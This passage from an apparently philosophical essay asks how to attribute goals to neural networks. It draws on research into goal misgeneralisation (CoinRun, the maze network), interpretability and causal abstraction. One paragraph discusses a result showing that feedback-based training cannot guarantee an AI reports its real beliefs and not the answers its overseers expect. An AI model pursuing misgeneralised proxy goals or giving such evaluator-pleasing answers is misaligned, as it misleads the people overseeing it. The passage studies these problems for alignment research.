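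One principle is *charity*, which broadly means interpreting people as having reasonable beliefs and desires and acting sensibly on them. Another is a preference for natural contents. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) discusses this preference as it applies to what words refer to, though he thinks the same problem arises for attitudes. We can refer to the object made up of the coffee in his cup, a nearby sparrow, his left shoe and the ink in a sentence, but it is a poor candidate compared with the sparrow. Lewis treats naturalness as a matter of degree, to be weighed against how well an interpretation fits in other respects.

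We can try both principles on the four pairs:

| Interpretation of the mouse | Acts sensibly? | Natural goal? |
|---|---|---|
| wants cheese and plans well | yes | yes |
| hates cheese and plans perversely | no | yes |
| wants nothing and follows a fixed rule | no, it has no reason to move | no goal |
| wants to make exactly the moves it makes | yes | no |

Charity alone would not rule out the last interpretation, since a mouse that wants to make these moves is perfectly rational. But its supposed goal is just a long list of situations and moves, so a preference for natural contents rules out that interpretation. Simplicity couldn't rule it out because we applied it to the pair as a whole. If we had applied it only to the reward, it would have favoured the reward of zero.

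Functional definitions already include some charity. A goal's role is to produce actions that tend to achieve it, so a state that reliably leads the mouse to cheese is a poor candidate for a hatred of cheese. Similarly, a route planner that picks the shortest route is not aiming for long journeys and repeatedly failing.

The principles help less when a system is only partly rational. Arghal and colleagues found that a language model moving around a grid could fetch a key it needed to unlock a door, but that a useless key also affected its moves. We could say it had a weak goal of getting the key, or that its only goal was to reach the exit and the key distracted it. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which fits both descriptions.

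The two principles can also conflict. Suppose someone puts in the maze a plastic copy of the cheese that looks the same from above, and the mouse heads straight for it. This is a mistake if the network's goal is cheese, but not if its goal is things that look like cheese from above. Charity therefore favours the second goal, while naturalness favours the first, because the second covers a more miscellaneous group of things. Lewis does not say exactly how to weigh the two principles, so there may be no fact about which goal the network has.

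For such ties, the postscript suggests that we can attribute to Karl either only what all the best interpretations agree on or everything that any of them assigns to him. The first, more cautious option seems better for the maze network. We can say that it steers the mouse to the cheese in ordinary mazes and leave open whether plastic would satisfy its goal.

### Moving the coin

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the CoinRun agent, which ran past coins to the end of the level, as an example of goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, "reach the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" all fitted the training equally well. Charity and naturalness wouldn't have helped to choose between them, since all three are sensible and fairly natural goals.

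The agent's behaviour with randomly placed coins counted against the goal "reach the coin", though it missed them less often than it would have if they had been invisible, so the coins may have had some influence. To distinguish between the other two goals, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent with the goal of reaching the wall should have stopped there or come back. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

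The network also had a second output, called the *critic*, which estimated future reward and helped to train the part that chose the moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, whether or not a coin was visible, with no clear difference between the two cases. The two outputs shared most of the network, yet they seemed to reflect different goals. A researcher who read the critic's values as the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stay by the wall.

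Before the tests, nobody knew what the agent was pursuing, but this wasn't role indeterminacy in the strict sense, because the trained agent was already disposed to go past a coin in the middle of a level. Langosco and colleagues compare the situation to a type of uncertainty in inverse reinforcement learning that new environments can remove. With shaping, by contrast, no new environment separates R from R′.

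Later work has examined how much variety in training is enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when coins appeared anywhere in the last 20% of the training levels, the agent later collected them anywhere in a level. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* describes an agent that learned to pursue moved coins after further training on levels that contained them, without reward information on those levels.

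Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few levels that separate the intended goal from a substitute may not be enough to teach an agent the intended one. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of the levels separate the two goals. An agent that pursues the substitute everywhere loses at most α on average, so if training stops within ε of the best possible score and α is no larger than ε, training may settle on the substitute. In two of their three small games, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the substitute until about 10% of levels separated the goals, while in the third, 1% was enough to prevent this.

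They also tested methods that concentrate training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, these methods worked when 1% of levels had it elsewhere, but were less reliable when such levels were rarer. In a game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score incorrectly.

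When training is compatible with several goals, the network still tends to behave as though it had settled preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then let each choose between two objects in 276 kinds of maze. They gave each object a score for each agent, and used the difference between two scores to predict which object the agent would reach first more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. The agents mostly had consistent preferences about new objects, although training had not required this.

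The preferences the agents settled on are harder to predict. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, and that agents trained on one object and then another kept some preference for features of the first. Colour mattered more in an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time.

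Some goals can't be separated during training the way moving the coin would separate them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that answers questions about things its developers can't observe, such as whether the sun shone at a remote weather station. The system might learn to report what it believes, or to give the answers its developers would judge correct. If their judgments are always right in training, a system with either goal can get full marks. The paper proves that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce the honest goal. The theorem doesn't cover methods that also examine the system's internals.

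### One realiser, one goal

We can now state how the number of realisers is related to the number of goals. Let P(x, G) mean that internal state x plays the role of goal G in a certain system. There are two uniqueness claims:

- unique realiser: for a given G, ∃!x P(x, G);
- unique goal: for a given x, ∃!G P(x, G).

The maze network with only circuit A active meets the first condition but not the second. Only A's weights steer the mouse, yet because of the plastic cheese, "reach cheese" and "reach what looks like cheese" describe what those weights do about equally well.

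The reverse case would be a chess program with two identical routines that check for checkmate. Each routine scores a move 1 if it gives checkmate and 0 otherwise, and the program plays the move with the highest total. We could remove either routine and the program would still play for checkmate. Any position that meets the rules for checkmate is checkmate, so chess has no equivalent of plastic cheese. The program's goal is therefore about as definite as a goal can be, even though it has two realisers.

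Having a single goal does not imply having a unique internal realiser, or vice versa, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Ablating circuits in the maze network would not show whether its goal is cheese or things that look like cheese, and moving the cheese would not show whether circuit B was helping to find it.

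## What inspection of trained networks has found

The invented maze network has two cheese-finding circuits because we designed it that way. Researchers who look inside a real network don't know in advance how many mechanisms it has, where one ends and the next begins, or whether anything in it plays the role of a goal. They usually pick out promising parts and interfere with them to see what changes.

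### The real maze network

Mini and colleagues studied a network that had learned to move a mouse through mazes to reach cheese, which was always in a 5-by-5 area at the top right. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

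Mini and colleagues could partly predict which way the mouse would go from three distances: from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, from the cheese to the decision square in a straight line, and from the cheese to the decision square along the corridors. These predictions were right 82.4% of the time, which removes over a third of the mistakes made by always guessing "cheese". The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was near. The straight-line distance from the decision square mattered even after they allowed for the distance along the corridors, although only the corridor distance affects how long the mouse takes to reach the cheese. They conclude that the network has more than one goal, and that seeing cheese close by tends to make it pursue the cheese.

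These results don't rule out a single goal that gives some weight to cheese and some to the corner, like the total of C's and D's scores in the planning network. The researchers next looked at the activations about halfway through the network. These form 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. They looked at pictures of the channels and found 11 whose highest activations tracked the cheese's position.

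They then tested these channels by *resampling*, or replacing their activations with those the network produces in a different maze. If the 11 channels carry only the position of the cheese, resampling should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved when it is in different places. In 200 mazes, resampling changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry the position of the cheese and, to a lesser extent, something else.

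A second test gave weaker results. Across all the squares of 30 mazes, resampling the 11 channels changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by an average of 1.26% with the cheese in a random place and 0.88% with it in the same place. For 11 other channels, chosen at random, the averages were 0.54% and 0.60%. All four averages may be small because many squares are in corridors, where the mouse has little to decide. But Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between 1.26% and 0.88% is smaller than they would expect if the 11 channels carried only the position of the cheese.

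It is also questionable whether these channels realise a goal. When the researchers resample them, the mouse heads for a different place, as if the cheese were there. Our small theory of the maze network predicts this behaviour if we alter the belief b, whereas altering the goal g should make the mouse pursue something other than cheese. Mini and colleagues call the channels representations of a goal, and they might mean "go here" rather than "there is cheese here", but both readings predict the same moves in these experiments.

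### How many mechanisms steer the mouse

To test how far they could redirect the mouse, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and raised a single activation in channel 55 at the point corresponding to a chosen square. They scored the result by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves on the direct path to that square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

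The difference between scores of 0.647 and 0.695 compounds because the probabilities multiply along a path. Over ten moves, the mouse has a 0.647¹⁰ ≈ 1.3% chance of making no wrong move with the lower score and a 2.6% chance with the higher one. Editing several channels worked better than even a stronger edit to one, so the extra channels did more than strengthen the signal.

Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better still. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they did not find. That is plausible, but the hand-made edit may also have been less effective because it poorly imitated the activations that real cheese produces in the 11 channels.

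In mazes that did contain cheese, editing channel 55 sometimes drew the mouse away from it. The later layers evidently act on this channel even when other channels indicate a different location, so it isn't merely a backup. The 11 channels might still be outputs of one circuit, because all the channels at this point in the network receive their inputs from the same earlier layers. The position of the cheese therefore has many realisers if we count channels, but the experiments don't establish how many circuits there are.

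There is better evidence that cheese-seeking and corner-seeking have at least partly separate mechanisms. The researchers recorded the network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. They made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze in which a path led to the extreme top right with one in which it didn't. Adding that vector sent the mouse to the corner more often. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects.

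Each edit worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it avoid the corner. We would expect the second result if other parts of the network also send the mouse to the corner, but it could equally mean the vector captured only part of one mechanism.

### Plans in Sokoban

Reaching cheese takes little planning, so researchers have also studied networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character must push each box on a grid onto a target. The character can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

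Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that runs its three main layers three times before each move. Its designers gave it no built-in means of simulating the game. The researchers trained probes on the activations for each square to predict the direction from which the character would next step onto that square, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if ever. The probes did much better than similar probes that saw only the board, and they worked at all three layers. The predicted directions tended to join up into routes from boxes to targets.

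To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. By default the network took the short route. The researchers edited one layer at a time to mark the short route as "never" and to point the character or box towards the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network then solved by the long route, with the results of random edits of similar size in brackets.

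| Layer edited | Character takes the long route | Box takes the long route |
|---|---|---|
| first | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| second | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| third | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

Each layer builds on the one before, and Bush and colleagues suggest that the network refines one plan as it passes through them. An edit can therefore work at three layers without the plan having three realisers, just as any of three people relaying one message in turn could change it. If the layers held independent copies and the network averaged them, editing one copy would often fail, as it would with circuits A and B.

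A plan also differs from a goal, because it specifies which way to push a box, while the goal explains why the network prefers plans that end with the box on a target. Finding a plan therefore doesn't settle whether the network is an inner optimiser, and one group of researchers has changed its answer. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of the same design and also found a plan that influenced its moves. They could read some pushes from the plan 50 steps ahead. But they found no representation of how good each plan was, and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by comparing several plans and choosing the best.

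A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found they could read the plan directly from individual channels. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as *path channels*, which mark where the character or a box will move and in which direction. The network starts pieces of path at the boxes and the targets and extends them towards each other. When a piece runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it. If the channels mark two directions for the same box, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker. Given two equally good routes, the network normally soon settled on one, but when the researchers cut the connections between the competing channels, both routes stayed active.

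They also ablated the path channels by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps while still letting them respond to the current board. This lowered the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6% when applied to all 59 path channels, by 41.3% for a random 37 of them, and by 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Ablating 63% of the path channels therefore did 72% as much damage as ablating them all, so they seem to divide up the storage of a plan more than they duplicate it. In the invented maze network, by contrast, removing one of the two circuits did almost no damage.

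Taufeeque and colleagues now say that the network is an inner optimiser that acts in an environment. They think a path channel's activation works partly as a value, because it is higher for moves that lead to a target and the network uses it to choose between paths. If they are right, the same activations serve as both the plan and its evaluation, and a definition that requires a separate realiser for each would not fit this network.

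The network usually takes short routes, but this apparent preference has no such realiser. Training deducts 0.1 points for each step in Sokoban, yet according to Taufeeque and colleagues, the path channels don't represent length. The network tends to choose a short path because its two ends meet sooner. By interfering with this process, they could make the network take the longer path. The case closely resembles Dennett's chess program, which seems to want its queen out early although no internal state represents that aim. Taking short routes belongs only to the network's behavioural objective, whereas getting the boxes onto the targets may be part of its learned objective.

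It is debatable whether this satisfies Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective and a search over options. The network keeps competing path segments active and selects among them, but it doesn't compare the total scores of complete plans. The researchers found similar channels and connections in four other independently trained networks, so the mechanism was not peculiar to one training run.

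### Parts that compensate for an ablation

Language models provide clearer examples of parts that take over from others. One much-studied task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, this name is copied to the output by three *attention heads*, which are components that move information from one word's position to another's. When researchers ablate these "name movers", later heads change what they do, so the model's performance falls by less than the name movers' own contribution, an effect called *self-repair*.

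An invented calculation shows how they measure it. Suppose each head adds to or subtracts from the model's preference for "Anna" over "Ben":

| Heads | Before ablation | After ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| name movers | +10 | 0 |
| negative heads | −4 | −1 |
| backup heads | 0 | +3 |
| total | +6 | +2 |

Without the name movers' 10 points, we would expect the total to fall from 6 to −4, but it falls only to 2. The difference of 6 points is self-repair:

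self-repair = change in total − change in the ablated heads = (−4) − (−10) = 6.

In the example, half of this comes from the negative heads and half from the backup heads, and only the backup heads are new realisers of the role. A negative head normally reduces the model's tendency to repeat a name. Once the name movers stop promoting "Anna", it has less to suppress and subtracts less, but it does not take over their role. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the real model. Other heads, which did not have a large negative effect before the ablation, began to contribute to the right answer after it.

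Self-repair is therefore not always evidence of redundant realisation. To tell whether it is, a researcher has to measure what each remaining part did before the ablation as well as after it. A head that helped all along is like circuit B when the later layers average the two results, while a head that starts to help only after the ablation is like circuit B when it is just a backup.

The effect also occurs beyond GPT-2 and this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it on a million tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary training text in a larger model, Pythia-1B, and found similar results across model sizes and families. Many heads in the later layers were subject to self-repair, but the repair was imperfect. These studies show that a single ablation can be as misleading in a real network as in the invented one. They don't show that any model's goals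 have backups, because copying a name is an ability, not a goal.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Ablation can show that a part matters, but it reveals little about what the part does. *Causal abstraction* tests this more strictly. We write down a simple algorithm, match each of its steps to a part of the network, and check that changing the part has the same effect as changing the step.

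For the maze network, the algorithm might have two steps: find the direction d of the cheese, then choose a move from d and the walls. Suppose we match d to some activations h. We run the network on a maze x, but replace h with the value it has in a different maze, x′. We do the same to d in the algorithm, and see whether the two make the same move:

N(x, h ← h(x′)) = A(x, d ← d(x′)).

Here N is the network's output, A is the algorithm's, and the arrow means "replaced by". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of such swaps for which the equation holds. Mini and colleagues in effect ran a looser version of this test when they resampled the cheese channels.

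Suppose the later layers average the results of circuits A and B, and the cheese is on the left in x and on the right in x′. If we swap only A's result, the algorithm's output is "go right", but the network averages left and right and may do either, so A's result alone fails the test. If we swap both results, the network goes right and passes. If B were only a backup, swapping A's result would be enough. The test can therefore show whether to match d to A's result alone or to both together.

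More than one match can pass the test. The later layers also compute the average of the two results, and if we swap that average instead, the mouse goes right again. So we can match d to the two results at one stage or to their average at the next, and the test gives us no reason to prefer either.

### Too many perfect matches

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how common this is using networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed *exclusive or*, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simple logic gates can compute this in several ways, such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". The researchers wanted to know which one the network used, and where.

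They tried two common strategies. First, they looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed exclusive or perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the full network that matched their steps. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

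It is easy to see how one neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is half the sum of its inputs, and we have to call every activation either 0 or 1:

| Inputs | Activation | Read as 1 if above 0.25 | Read as 1 if above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the first reading the neuron computes "or", and on the second it computes "and". Both readings may be consistent with the rest of the network, depending on what the next layer does.

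Some of this multiplicity seems harmless. A network with six hidden neurons can't contain 85 entirely separate circuits, so many of them must overlap heavily, as circuit A does with its copies that lack one neuron. Our relaxed uniqueness clause would count the closest of these as one. The two readings in the table arise because we required everything to be labelled 0 or 1, and "half the sum of the inputs" describes the neuron better than either. Running a circuit on its own shows that it could do the job, but doesn't show that the whole network relies on it.

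But these points don't account for the second strategy's results, which came from interventions on the full network. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations when they trained more networks on various logic gates. As they increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match under the second. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it had fewer spare neurons, but the reduction levelled off after about four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

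Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that we should reject a completely different account of a network merely because it uses one more neuron. They say we might not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict and control the network. They concede that large language models may behave differently from their tiny networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

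### From Putnam's rock to untrained networks

Putnam's argument that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton also depends on a very permissive way of matching physical states to the automaton's states. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, P and Q, and a rock passes through four different physical states, r₁ to r₄. If we define P as "r₁ or r₃" and Q as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes from P to Q, back to P and on to Q, so by this standard it realises the automaton. If we can do the same for any automaton, including one that describes a mind, it means nothing to say that a system realises one.

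Chalmers replied in 1996 that the match must hold both for what the rock happens to do and for what it would do if it started in another state or received another input. A rock does not generally meet this condition. But he found the condition still too weak for simple automata, since a rock with a clock and an adjustable dial would satisfy it for any automaton without inputs. He therefore required the automaton's state to have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, and those parts to affect one another in the way the automaton specifies.

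Interchange interventions already include Chalmers's first requirement, because they test what a network would do with activations that it would not otherwise have had. It turns out that they can still be far too permissive without something like his second. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered matches that may scramble all the activations in a layer, in any reversible way, before assigning them to the steps of an algorithm. They prove that, with no limit on this scrambling, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, under these conditions:

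- there is a finite or countable set of possible inputs;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- for every possible output, some setting of each layer's activations would produce it;
- the network has enough neurons in each layer to match the algorithm's steps in order.

The second and third conditions make this possible. If every input produces different activations, a complicated enough match can recover the input from them and compute any step of any algorithm. It can then simulate a change in that step by mapping the change to activations that produce the required output. The match therefore performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

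Sutter and colleagues found that this can happen in practice. They gave models from the Pythia family the same kind of task as "Ben gave a book to", and tested a two-step algorithm that first works out the order of the names. When they allowed a complicated match between the algorithm and the model, the algorithm perfectly fitted even untrained models with random weights. It also fitted two small trained models that could not do the task. The researchers measured the fit on examples they had not used to find the match, and this did not expose the problem.

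They got more sensible results when they allowed only *linear* matches, in which each step of the algorithm corresponds to weighted sums of activations. The linear match was nearly perfect only for the fully trained model, and it improved during training roughly in step with the model's performance, so this restriction distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't.

### Which restrictions help

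The claim that a network carries out an algorithm has content only if some networks would fail the test. There are several ways to ensure this:

| Restriction on the match | What it excludes | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| must predict the effects of interventions | Putnam's rock | parts whose effects self-repair hides |
| gives each step its own neurons | arbitrary scrambling | a step spread over neurons that also serve other steps |
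| uses only weighted sums of activations | the perfect matches with random weights | information that a network stores in a more complicated way |
| must fit a trained network better than an untrained one | success that comes from the match itself | useful structure that was there before training |

The second restriction is closest to Chalmers's. The third is weaker, because two steps can share the same neurons as long as they depend on different combinations of them. Many researchers use it, but it rests partly on an uncertain assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. They call the choice a dilemma, because a strict rule may miss real mechanisms while a loose one will find mechanisms that aren't there. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks that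 store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, but says that no pretrained language model was then known to use such a representation as a causal variable. For now, it seems reasonable to start with linear matches and demand extra evidence for anything more complicated.

These restrictions do not guarantee a unique match. Méloux and colleagues matched steps to separate groups of neurons and required perfect results under intervention, and still found many matches in most networks. A good test can rule out that an untrained network pursues cheese, but still leave several sets of weights that qualify equally well as the goal in a trained one.

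A researcher who wants to show that a goal has exactly one realiser must therefore first decide what counts as a candidate. She might consider only circuits that share few neurons, influence the mouse's moves in the intact network, and correspond linearly to the goal. If she finds one such circuit and disabling it leaves the mouse wandering at random, she has good evidence that no other circuit of this kind was steering the mouse or could have taken over. In the real maze network, Mini and colleagues found that moving the cheese still steered the mouse better than editing all the channels they had identified, which suggests that those channels were not the only realiser.
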